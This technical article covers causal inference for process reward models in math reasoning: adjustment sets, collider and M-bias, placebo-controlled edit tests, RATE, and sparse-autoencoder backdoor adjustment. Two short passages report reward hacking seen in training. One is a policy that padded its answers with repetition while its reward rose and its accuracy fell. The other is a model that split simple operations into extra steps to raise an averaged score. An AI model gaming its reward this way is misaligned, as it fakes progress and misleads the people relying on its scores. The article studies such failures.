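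Timing is a poor guide to whether to condition on a variable. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) gives a graph in which conditioning on a variable that arises after the cause blocks a backdoor path. A labelling platform that sends hard problems to stricter annotators would create such a path: validity ← difficulty → annotator → label. The platform chooses the annotator after the step exists, but conditioning on the annotator is still right. It would be wrong if the platform sent suspicious-looking steps to the stricter annotators, because validity would then affect the assignment.

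Step position is also a confounder, because later steps have more earlier work to inherit errors from and leave a completion model less to do. Position should be measured as a count from the start rather than as a fraction of the whole solution, because an invalid step can lengthen the rest of the solution and so change that fraction.

Conditioning on a step's position requires more care when the data stop at the first error. Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first one labelled incorrect, and the PRM800K annotators stopped there too. A tenth step then appears only if the first nine passed, which is more likely with an easy problem or a strong writer. Tenth steps by weak writers therefore come mostly from easy problems. Conditioning on position alone would create an association between writer and difficulty, so the adjustment set should include both.

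The list of variables to condition on is shorter if the outcome is the PRM's score on new text. Annotators cannot influence that score after training, and the writer can influence it only through the text.

### Why the preceding steps are a confounder

An error in an earlier step makes later steps more likely to be invalid. It also makes continuations likely to fail, so a later step can get a bad label even if it is valid. The preceding steps therefore affect both validity and the label.

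Consider an invented set of 1,000 steps with completion labels, where "valid" means that a step follows from the lines before it.

| Preceding steps | Validity | Steps | Good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | valid | 450 | 80% |
| Sound | invalid | 50 | 40% |
| Flawed | valid | 150 | 10% |
| Flawed | invalid | 350 | 4% |

Valid steps get good labels 62.5% of the time and invalid ones 8.5%, a difference of 54 percentage points. But the difference is only 40 points among steps that follow sound ones, and 6 points among steps that follow flawed ones. Since half of the steps follow sound ones, the adjusted effect is the average of the two, 23 points.

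This adjustment conditions on whether the preceding steps contain an error and on nothing else about them. Conditioning on their full text would violate overlap, because most partial solutions occur only once. A developer can avoid this problem by sampling several next steps from the same partial solution.

The average of 23 points is also of little use for scoring a step, because the effect depends so heavily on what came before. It makes more sense to define the score given the preceding steps. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, do this with a method called Conditional Reward Modeling. Let z be the first step at which the solution enters a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer. The model estimates

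h(t) = P(z = t | z ≥ t),

the probability that step t goes wrong given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for step t is log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t)). The rewards for all the steps add up to the log of the probability that the solution succeeds.

Suppose h is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 for three successive steps. The probability of still being on course is 0.90 after the first step, 0.45 after the second and about 0.41 after the third. A PRM that estimates the chance of success would give the third step 0.41, which is low mostly because of the second step. Conditional Reward Modeling gives the third step log 0.9 = −0.11, the same as the first, and gives the second log 0.5 = −0.69.

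*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes an ordinary PRM as computing its score from the problem and all the steps so far, so the claim by Zhang, Shan and colleagues that most PRMs assess each step in isolation needs qualifying. An ordinary PRM can take an earlier error into account, but its score for the current step still includes the effect of that error.

To train the model, Zhang, Shan and colleagues raise S at the last step for solutions with the right answer. For the others they lower it, and also raise the probability that the model assigns to the labelled first wrong step. They compared the result with an ordinary PRM trained on the same *Math-Shepherd* data:

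| Use of the score | Ordinary PRM | Conditional Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 128, MATH500 (Qwen2.5-3B reward model) | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Best of 128, GSM-Plus (Llama 3.1-8B reward model) | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| Beam search with 100 samples, MATH500 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 60.1% | 64.1% |
| After reinforcement learning, MATH500 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 71.6% | 77.8% |

The gains are larger in beam search and reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection. We would expect this if the preceding steps were the problem, because both depend on scores for individual steps or partial solutions. During reinforcement learning with the ordinary PRM, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the language model filled its answers with repetition.

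The conditional formula explains only part of this. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained their model without labels for the first wrong step, its best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% of a majority vote. Using a tenth of those labels raised it to 47.6%. Final answers alone evidently give the model too little information about which step went wrong.

Conditioning on the preceding steps also does not change what the labels mean. Training treats every solution with a correct final answer as having no wrong states, so a faulty step still counts as good if the solution recovers from it.

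### What happens when we select on the score

Conditioning on a PRM's score can create an association between independent variables. In the earlier collider example, validity and polish were independent, each with probability one half. If a step scores high whenever it has either quality, then among high scorers, polish seems to lower the chance of validity by 50 percentage points.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive the size of this bias for any scoring rule. Let q be the share of valid steps and let s(p, v) be the probability of a high score for a step with polish p and validity v, each 0 or 1. The bias in the difference is

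q(1 − q) × [s(0,0) s(1,1) − s(1,0) s(0,1)] / {[q s(1,1) + (1 − q) s(1,0)] × [q s(0,1) + (1 − q) s(0,0)]}.

For the example above, this gives 0.25 × (0 − 1) / (1 × 0.5) = −0.5.

The bias also appears under a less rigid rule. Suppose polish and validity are still independent, but the chances of a high score are the four acceptance rates from the worked example. Among high-scoring steps, 54% of the polished ones are valid, compared with 80% of the plain ones, so the bias is −0.26.

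The bias can also be zero or positive. The bracket in the numerator is zero when polish multiplies the chance of a high score by the same factor for valid and invalid steps. It is positive when validity and polish together raise that chance by more than the product of their separate factors. Suppose a step scores high 90% of the time if it is both valid and polished, 20% if it is only one of these, and 10% if it is neither. Among high scorers, polished steps are then 15 percentage points more likely to be valid than unpolished ones. An analyst who doesn't know the scoring rule cannot tell which way the bias goes.

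This matters because developers often look for a PRM's faults among the steps it scored highly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and an obvious way to study the problem is to collect high-scoring steps. If polished steps in that collection were more often wrong, a developer might decide to penalise polish, but the selection itself could have produced the pattern. Song and colleagues also select partly on the score when they screen for features by comparing high-scoring wrong steps with normal ones.

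Conditioning on an effect of the outcome has one legitimate use, which is to test whether the cause has zero effect on the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues note that if the effect is zero, the conditioning creates no association between the two. This holds only if the cause can affect the conditioned variable solely through the outcome. A PRM's score fails this requirement when the outcome is the label, because the PRM takes the step itself as input.

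### When conditioning removes part of the effect

The solution's final answer is a mediator when annotators know the right answer, and a calculation shows how much conditioning on it can remove. Suppose validity raises the chance of a right answer from 0.4 to 0.8, and annotators accept steps at these rates:

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Invalid step | 0.70 | 0.30 |

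Valid steps are then accepted at a rate of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and invalid ones at a rate of 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.46. The total effect of validity is 0.36. With the final answer held fixed, the difference is 0.20 in both columns, so the adjustment removes 0.16 of the 0.36. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias.

Conditioning on a variable that the mediator influences causes a similar problem. A developer without reference answers might condition on whether a solution agrees with the majority vote, which depends partly on whether its answer is correct. Suppose that, in a linear model, validity has a correlation of 0.5 with final-answer correctness, which has a correlation of 0.8 with majority agreement. If all of validity's effect runs through final-answer correctness, conditioning on agreement removes 57% of it.

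A developer might want only the direct effect of validity, the smaller figure of 0.20, without the leniency that comes from a right answer. Conditioning on the final answer isolates this effect only if no unrecorded variable influences both the final answer and the label. The writer's skill might influence both. Among solutions with right answers, those with an invalid step needed a good recovery, so they come more often from skilled writers. If annotators also like the way skilled writers write, the invalid steps in this group get better labels than their validity warrants. In a linear model where validity has no direct effect and the other three effects are each 0.5, conditioning on the final answer gives an estimated direct effect of −0.17.

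Existing PRMs already depend heavily on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a large share of the lowest step scores fell on the step that states the answer, so scoring a solution by its lowest step largely means judging its answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes PRMs that estimate the chance of eventual success from those that estimate whether a step is correct. For the first kind, the final answer is the outcome, so conditioning on it leaves no effect to estimate.

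Step length is harder to classify, because at least three graphs are plausible:

- Length lies on the backdoor path described earlier, which runs from difficulty (or the writer's habits) through length to the label. Conditioning on the problem and the writer then makes conditioning on length unnecessary.
- Validity influences length, for example because a correct argument has to cover a case that an incorrect one leaves out. Length is then a mediator.
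- Length influences validity. Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. If a short step is invalid because it leaves no room for the justification, length is a confounder and belongs in the set.

Length may both influence validity and carry part of validity's effect. A single measure of length then cannot separate the two roles, and correcting for length can penalise steps that need to be long.

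The same difficulty arises with stock phrases. "It is easy to see that" probably reflects the writer's habits, but "let's check" may introduce an actual check. Zhang, Shan and colleagues found that reflective expressions like "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy on MATH500 rose during reinforcement learning with their method. This is a good reason not to treat all such expressions as style, though it does not prove that they improved the reasoning.

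### M-bias

A variable can come before the step, influence neither validity nor the label, and still be a bad control. Suppose difficult problems lead to more invalid steps and to longer preceding text. Suppose also that some writers are verbose, which lengthens the preceding text too, and that annotators like verbose writing in the current step. The path is

validity ← difficulty → length of preceding text ← verbosity → label.

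The length of the preceding text is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path, which is otherwise blocked. Among solutions with equally long preceding text, easier problems tend to have more verbose writers. Valid steps then get better labels partly because their writers are verbose, so the effect of validity looks larger than it is. This is called M-bias because the graph is shaped like an M.

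Statisticians have argued at length about whether this matters in practice. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the bias for linear models. If a and b are the effects of the first hidden cause on X and on the collider, and c and d are the effects of the second on the collider and on Y, all in standard deviations, then the size of the bias is

|abcd| / (1 − (ab)²).

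This is roughly a product of four numbers below 1, so it is usually small. It is 0.0016 when all four effects are 0.2 and 0.0082 when all four are 0.3.

Confounding usually causes much more bias than adjusting for a collider does. Suppose the length of the preceding text also influences both validity and the label, making it a confounder as well as a collider. If all six effects are 0.2, adjusting for length changes the bias from 0.056 to −0.0017. When the six effects are equal, adjusting gives the smaller bias over about 75% of their possible values. Adjusting can also help when the variable is not a confounder, if the two hidden causes are correlated. If that correlation and the effects a, b and c are all 0.2, adjusting removes about 29% of the bias. Ding and Miratrix conclude that, in linear systems, adjusting for all variables that precede the cause is reasonable except in extreme cases.

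Those extreme cases matter more here than in the social sciences because nearly deterministic relations, which Ding and Miratrix regard as rare in social data, are common in data about PRMs, where programs compute many variables from others. The formula gives a bias of 0.07 when all four effects are 0.5, and 0.32 when they are 0.7. Ding and Miratrix's finding supports conditioning on background variables such as the problem, the writer and the preceding steps. It does not show that selecting on the score is safe, and doing so gave a bias of −0.5 in the example above.

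### Settling on a set when the graph is disputed

People who know the data well may still disagree about an arrow in the causal graph. Cinelli and colleagues point out that whether a variable is a good control can depend on which others are in the adjustment set. The following procedure therefore compares whole sets instead of judging variables one at a time.

1. **Agree on the target.** Decide whether effects that pass through length or the final answer should count. People who disagree about conditioning on length may want different quantities, in which case no graph will settle the matter.

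2. **Draw every graph that someone will defend.** The order in which the data arose rules out many arrows. The problem comes before the solution, and a step cannot influence the lines before it. Include the rules by which someone chose the steps for labelling, since restricting a dataset has the same effect as conditioning on the variable used to restrict it.

3. **Remove the effects of validity.** Leave out any variable that validity influences in every graph, unless the target excludes effects through it. This normally removes the score and the final answer. If high scores determined which steps annotators saw, label a random sample as well.

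4. **Look for a set that works in every graph.** Programs such as dagitty can list the valid sets for each one. Suppose one person thinks that difficulty influences length and another that validity does, while both agree that annotators favour length. Conditioning on the problem, the writer and the preceding steps can satisfy both, because it blocks the path from difficulty and leaves length free to act as a mediator. It fails if length influences validity, as a third person may believe.

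5. **If no such set exists, compare the likely errors.** For a background variable that may be either a confounder or a collider, Ding and Miratrix's results favour including it. They also describe the disjunctive cause criterion, under which one controls for every variable that causes X, Y or both. A variable that influences only validity is the exception to make when unrecorded confounding is likely. For a variable such as length, an experiment that changes it while keeping validity fixed can show whether it affects the label, but not whether it affects validity.

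6. **Calculate the result with each remaining set.** If the sets rank the candidate solutions in the same order, the dispute does not affect the selection. If they don't, collect careful validity labels for the solutions that they rank differently, and report the range of estimates until those labels are available. A sensitivity analysis can then show how strong a disputed arrow, or an unrecorded variable, would have to be to change the ranking.

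## Testing whether a suspected feature moves the score

A PRM is much easier to experiment on than annotators are, because it can score any text a developer writes. Yet claims that a reward model is biased often rest on a correlation between some feature and the score. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), for example, the evidence that a chat reward model favours length is a plot of the lengths and scores of 4,000 responses.

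This kind of correlation can arise even when the feature has no effect on the score. In the worked example, 80% of polished steps are valid, compared with 20% of plain ones. A perfect PRM that gave 1 to every valid step and 0 to every invalid one would score polished steps 0.60 higher on average, even though polish had no effect on its scores. A PRM that had learned the four acceptance rates would average 0.92 on polished steps and 0.24 on plain ones. That difference of 0.68 is larger than the true effect of polish, which is 0.50.

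*LUCID* (2026) gives a real example in which the language model GPT-5-mini graded reasoning steps. The model's errors varied with step length, but the longest steps were mostly computations, which it under-rated wherever they appeared in a solution. Much of the pattern may therefore come from the type of step, but an analyst who looked only at length could conclude that the model penalizes steps for being long.

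Editing the feature avoids this problem. If a developer lengthens a step without changing its reasoning, both versions answer the same question, come from the same writer and are equally valid, so none of these factors can explain a difference in score. But an edit to text usually changes more than one thing. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) treats this as omitted variable bias, in which the rest of the wording distorts the estimated effect of the attribute being studied.

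### How RATE cancels rewriting errors

Reber and colleagues designed their method, RATE, for imperfect edits. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response to change one attribute and nothing else, but GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well. To see how much this matters, they took film reviews that begin with a vowel and added typos to them. Beginning with a vowel should not affect the reward. One review went through these stages:

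1. The original begins with a vowel and is full of typos. Its reward is −7.6.
2. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant and also corrects the typos. The reward rises to −5.6.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stay corrected, and the reward stays at −5.6.

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because GPT-4o has tidied both.

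Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of response y in which the attribute has the value w, and let R be the reward. RATE's estimate for a single response is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute; and
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

Averaging over the responses with the attribute, those without it, or all of them estimates the three effects defined earlier.

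Reber and colleagues prove that these estimates are unbiased under the two assumptions above. Additivity means the reward is a sum, f(W, Z) + g(ξ), where W is the attribute, Z is everything rewriting leaves unchanged, such as the topic, and ξ is everything else it may change, such as typos. Because the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, g has the same expected value for both rewrites, so subtracting one reward from the other leaves f(1, Z) − f(0, Z) on average.

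This notation also gives the errors of simpler estimates. If half the responses have the attribute, comparing each original with one rewrite gives an error of half the difference in average g between originals with the attribute and those without it. Comparing the two groups directly gives an error of the whole difference, plus any difference due to Z. If typos lowered the score by 2.0 in every review that begins with a vowel and the other reviews had no typos, the errors would be −1.0 and −2.0. In the experiment, both estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added typos, while RATE stayed near zero.

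They also tested RATE on a classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive. Length should hardly affect this prediction. They varied the association between length and positive reviews from none to perfect. The estimate from direct comparison changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and RATE's estimate stayed the same.

On real reward models, direct comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. For example, a reward model called ArmoRM scored a short, carelessly typed answer about video games at 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite gave 0.147. Using only the first rewrite gives a length effect of 0.038, but RATE gives 0.007, so most of the gain came from tidier prose. RATE also cast doubt on a reward model built to correct the biases of an earlier one. The newer model improved less on length than direct comparison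 suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

None of these was a PRM, and RATE's assumptions are harder to satisfy for reasoning. A rewriter may add a missing justification when it lengthens a step and remove one when it shortens a step, so the unintended changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Repairs can bias the estimate even when they are equally common in both directions. Suppose the rewriter corrected every invalid step in the worked example while changing its polish. RATE would then always compare two valid versions and estimate the effect of polish as 0.35 instead of 0.50. That estimate would leave out the 0.65 that polish adds to invalid steps, which matters most to anyone worried about rewarding bad reasoning.

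### Edits that keep the reasoning

Zheng and colleagues tested whether length affects PRM scores by lengthening the solution steps for problems from two mathematics datasets, MATH500 and GSM-Plus. They either duplicated the text of each step or had a DeepSeek language model expand it, with instructions to keep the meaning, the number of steps and any mistakes. They checked 300 expanded passages by hand and found that 95.3% kept their meaning. The longer versions consistently scored higher, and they based their length correction on this result.

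Zheng and colleagues plot the scores but do not name the PRM or give the average increase. They also did not test a rewording of the same length, so DeepSeek's more fluent prose could account for some of the rise. Duplicating steps would help settle this because it adds no new wording, but the plot shows only the expanded steps. Duplicated text may not deserve the same score anyway. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for PRMs, has them judge redundancy separately from validity, and a PRM whose score combines the two should give a repeated step a lower score.

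*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions. A language model wrote the solutions, then inserted an error near the middle of about half of them. The paper edited each solution in three ways: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that do not depend on each other, and putting phrases like "Clearly" and "By definition" in front of steps. It measured the correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer before and after each edit. The table gives the fall in that correlation, followed by the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

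| PRM | Correlation before | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 (22.4%) | 0.152 (32.8%) | 0.011 (6.5%) |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 (11.8%) | 0.115 (30.2%) | 0.020 (9.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 (47.6%) | 0.035 (21.5%) | 0.015 (13.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 (38.8%) | 0.049 (15.1%) | 0.010 (8.1%) |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 (1.9%) | −0.014 (1.4%) | 0.002 (2.8%) |

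Math-Shepherd and Skywork were most sensitive to the order of steps, while Qwen and DeepSeek were most sensitive to added steps. RLHFlow's scores already had little correlation with correctness, so that correlation could not fall much.

The two measures can disagree. Adding steps to Math-Shepherd's solutions lowered the average score by 0.027, yet 22.4% of the scores rose by more than 10%. Low scores also pass a relative threshold more easily. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 is enough, while a score of 0.95 cannot rise by 10%.

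The results for reordering are probably somewhat inflated. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid. Shihab and colleagues removed only 6.3% of all solutions, for any reason, so if the sample was representative, some invalid reorderings must have stayed in, and those should score lower.

Inserting confident phrases lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.011, and the effect may not be specific to confidence. As a control, Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler, which lowered the correlation by about as much (0.012 ± 0.005). They call the filler's effect insignificant, although they report 95% intervals in the same form and this one excludes zero.

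### Rewording compared with broken logic

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, compared edits that should not change the score with edits that should lower it. They used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench and scored them with two PRMs. These are the average changes in the score of the whole solution:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
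| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording a solution or changing its verbosity moved the score by less than 0.1 in the great majority of cases. Breaking the logic had a much less consistent effect. When solutions contained an unfounded assumption, Qwen's PRM scored some near zero and left the scores of many others almost unchanged. Some of those almost unchanged scores may have been right, because an added assumption does not always affect the argument.

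It is unclear which PRM misses which errors, because Tiwari and colleagues' text and table disagree. They write that Skywork reliably penalises a mismatched question, typically by about 0.8, and that Qwen's PRM largely fails to, but the averages in their table suggest the opposite. Both the text and the table support the conclusion that neither PRM detects broken logic dependably.

The score changes for rewording may also be small partly because of how the pairs were checked. GPT-4o checked every pair, but Tiwari and colleagues inspected by hand only those whose score changed by more than 0.5. A faulty edit that GPT-4o missed could therefore be excluded only if it produced a large change. This selection on the outcome makes the PRMs look steadier than they are.

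Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Removing the problem statement hardly changed the scores, but altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them a lot. A PRM could produce both sets of results by checking whether the numbers and statements in a text agree with one another, but not whether the argument is valid.

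### Why the results on length differ

Zheng and colleagues found that longer steps score higher, while Tiwari and colleagues found almost no effect. Some of the disagreement comes from using "length" for two different edits. Both groups added words within steps, whereas Shihab and colleagues added whole steps. The effect of an added step depends heavily on how step scores are combined.

Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of s, the overall score changes by

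m(s − r) / (k + m),

provided that the original steps keep their scores. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and we insert two restatements that score 0.95 each, somewhere before the last step.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.725 | 0.800 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.132 |

The average rises because the new steps dilute the bad one. The increase is just over 10%, enough for Shihab and colleagues to count the average as inflated. The minimum and the last score do not change, and the product falls. In practice the original steps may also get new scores, since the score a PRM gives a step depends on everything before it.

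The two results for Qwen's PRM may differ because one uses the average step score and the other uses the minimum. Added steps raised the average score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions, but wordier steps changed the minimum score by only −0.01. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that averaging also caused problems in training, where language models split simple operations into needless steps, which raised their reward.

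*StrictPRMBench* (Pengfei Zheng, 2026) measured how much the rule for combining step scores affects best-of-N selection. Zheng deleted a step from one solution and put the shortened copy into a pool of 32 candidates, replacing another candidate. For all seven PRMs and on both problem sets, this changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which does not automatically penalise extra steps. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points but was only about 1 to 2 points for Qwen's PRM.

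Using the minimum step score as the overall score can also hide an effect on individual steps, because making a step wordier can raise the overall score only if that step scores lowest. Tiwari and colleagues' result for Qwen's PRM is therefore compatible with wordiness raising the scores of most other steps. How often the final step scores lowest also varies between PRMs. Zhang and colleagues found that it did so in more than 40% of cases for Math-Shepherd and Skywork but much less often for Qwen's PRMs, so the minimum tends to come from different parts of a solution for different PRMs.

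For Skywork, Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score, which fell by 0.03 on average even though that step had also become wordier. This is better evidence that PRMs do not generally give wordy steps higher scores, because using the last step's score does not hide an increase in it. The tests show that added steps can inflate an averaged score, especially with Qwen's and DeepSeek's PRMs. They do not show that PRMs in general score longer steps higher. Zheng and colleagues' PRM may well do so, but anyone using a different PRM needs to test it before correcting for length.

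### Style as the confounder

In Song and colleagues' account, style biases the labels and the PRM learns that bias, so changing a solution's style should change its score. The closest tests give this account little support as a general explanation. Rewording changed average scores by 0.02 or less, and confident phrases harmed Math-Shepherd no more than neutral filler did. The number and order of steps mattered more, but these are part of a solution's structure, and which one matters depends on the PRM. "Style" is therefore too broad a variable to adjust for without testing its parts.

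The tests do not rule out an effect of style either, because GPT-4o's rewordings probably cover a narrow range of styles. The score may differ more between rough notes and a textbook proof than between two tidy paraphrases.

Wrong steps can also score highly for another reason. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* traces part of the problem to imbalanced training data. Even a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first error, so good labels can outnumber bad ones and push a PRM towards high scores. If a PRM gives 0.9 to both the polished and plain versions of an invalid step, adjusting for polish leaves the score at 0.9.

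Even a clear effect on the score would not prove that a feature is a confounder, because these edits cannot show whether the feature influences validity. The test can identify a feature that the PRM rewards for no good reason, which may be worth removing whether or not it is a confounder.

### A test protocol

A test of one feature needs a comparison with an edit that should have no effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call for such a baseline and liken it to a placebo. They found that changing a patient's gender in medical questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a sentence did so 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. The size of the placebo edit also matters, because for two of three medical questions, the share of changed answers more than doubled when paraphrases altered 60% of the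 text instead of 5%.

The following protocol applies this to a PRM, with step length as the example.

1. **Fix what will be measured.** Record the score of every step, and the score of the whole solution under the rule that will be used in practice. Record log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), as well, because a score close to 1 has little room to rise. On that scale, going from 0.98 to 0.99 is as large a change as going from 0.33 to 0.50.

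2. **Sample without looking at the scores.** Include valid and invalid steps, from several writers and levels of difficulty. A sample of high-scoring mistakes would bring back the selection problem described earlier.

3. **Write the edited versions.** For each step, make a longer version with the same reasoning and a placebo version that changes a similar share of the words but keeps the length. If a language model writes the longer version, it should write the placebo too. Where the feature can be reversed, add RATE's second rewrite as a further check.

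4. **Add an edit that should matter.** Break each valid step and repair each invalid one, changing as little as possible. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* uses edits in both directions and reports how often the reward moves the right way. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) also combines a correctness edit with a harmless prefix, which shows whether the two interact. Fixed rules, such as replacing one number, make the correctness edit without the help of a language model.

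5. **Check the edits before scoring them.** *DynaCF* (2026) requires edited answers to keep every number from the original, and sets stricter limits on changed wording for mathematics than for ordinary text. People should then judge validity without knowing the scores or the purpose of the edit. If one version of a step fails, drop all of its versions. Report the failure rate for each edit, since an edit that often repairs mistakes is not a test of length.

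6. **Subtract the placebo.** The effect of length on one step is the score of the longer version minus the score of the placebo. Average it separately for valid and invalid steps, and compute the confidence interval by resampling problems, because steps from the same problem are not independent. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an average effect of 0.03 with 80% probability takes about 350 problems.

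7. **Compare the effect with that of validity.** Then repeat best-of-N selection with the edited solutions and count how often a different solution wins, since a small effect can decide between close candidates.

Suppose a test gave these average scores:

| Steps | Original | Placebo | Longer | Validity reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Invalid | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

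Without the placebo, length would seem to add 0.03 to the scores of valid steps and 0.09 to those of invalid ones. Subtracting the placebo's effect reduces these increases to 0.01 and 0.06. Validity affects the PRM's score far more than length does, but adding length raises the scores of invalid steps more than those of valid ones, narrowing the gap between them from 0.39 to 0.34.

Yang and colleagues point out that a placebo paraphrase that alters the meaning makes the baseline too large and can hide a real effect. A placebo also must not change the feature under test. This is easy to ensure for length but hard for polish, because almost any rewording by a language model changes how polished a step is. To test polish, a developer could use several placebos, including small edits made by hand, and check whether the estimate stays similar across them.

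## Backdoor adjustment through the reward model's internal features

Song and colleagues' method, Causal Reward Adjustment (CRA), changes the feature inside the PRM rather than rewriting the step. It scores each step several times with the feature set to different values, then takes a weighted average of the scores. It doesn't require retraining the PRM or the language model that writes the solutions. Song and colleagues published CRA in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in March 2026.

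### How the method works

A PRM is a stack of layers. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces an activation, which is a list of d numbers that the next layer takes as input. In a PRM built on Mistral-7B, d is 4,096. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, so Song and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder for each layer. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of features, few of which should be active at once. For an activation h, the features z and the reconstruction ĥ are

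z = ReLU(Wₑh + b) and ĥ = W_d z,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list z has 8d entries, or 32,768 when d is 4,096. The matrix W_d is the transpose of Wₑ, so the direction that detects a feature is also the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average over all tokens of

(1/d)‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the sum of all feature activations times α = 0.001, pushes features towards zero. The training texts were 18,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, written by three language models and containing more than 190,000 steps.

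The next task is to find the features that play the part of the confounder Z. Song and colleagues take steps from beam search and give the label 1 to those that are mathematically wrong but have a high score. Every other step gets the label 0 and counts as normal, including wrong steps with low scores. For each feature j, they compare the mean activations μ₁ and μ₀ in the two groups:

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀),

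where σ² is the variance and n the number of steps. They keep a feature if |t| is above 4.0 and at least one of the means is above zero. Activations cannot be negative, so the second condition excludes only features that were never active.

If the two groups did not really differ, only about 2 of 32,768 features would pass a threshold of 4.0 by chance. But the threshold reflects statistical certainty, not the size of the difference. A difference of 0.18 standard deviations is enough to pass with 1,000 steps in each group, and 0.06 is enough with 10,000.

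CRA then needs the distribution P(Z), which Song and colleagues call the prior. They record the feature's activation in all steps and divide its range into bins. Each bin's weight is the share of steps whose activation falls in it, and its midpoint represents all the values in the bin.

To score a step x, CRA replaces the selected feature's activation with one of the midpoints, leaves the other features unchanged and decodes the result into an activation. The PRM continues from there and produces a score, which Song and colleagues take as E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. The adjusted score is the average over all midpoints:

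R(x) = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

Suppose a feature's activations run from 0 to 3 and are split into three bins with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A wrong step has the feature at 2.6 and an original score of 0.90. With the feature set to the bin midpoints of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the PRM scores the step 0.60, 0.75 and 0.88, and the weighted average gives an adjusted score of 0.66. A sound step without the feature has an original score of 0.70. Its scores at the same midpoints are 0.72, 0.78 and 0.85, so its adjusted score is 0.75 and it now ranks above the wrong step.

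In this example, a step that lacks the feature counts as having it at 0.5, the midpoint of the lowest bin. A separate bin for zero would avoid this. The averaging also adds computation, since with ten bins every candidate step needs ten runs through the layers above the edit.

### Averaging compared with deletion

A correction that sets the feature to zero and scores the step once would take less compute. Whether CRA ranks steps differently from this correction depends on how the feature combines with the rest of the step.

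Suppose the score is a sum, a(x) + b(z), where a depends on the rest of the step and b on the feature. The weighted average is then

a(x) + Σ b(z) · P(Z = z).

The second term is the same for every candidate. Deletion gives a(x) + b(0), where b(0) is also constant, so both methods rank the candidates by a(x), whatever the prior. Some reward models have this additive form by design. *IR³* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward function whose final stage is linear, so each feature adds its activation times a fixed coefficient to the reward. Averaging over one of those features would produce the same ranking as deleting it.

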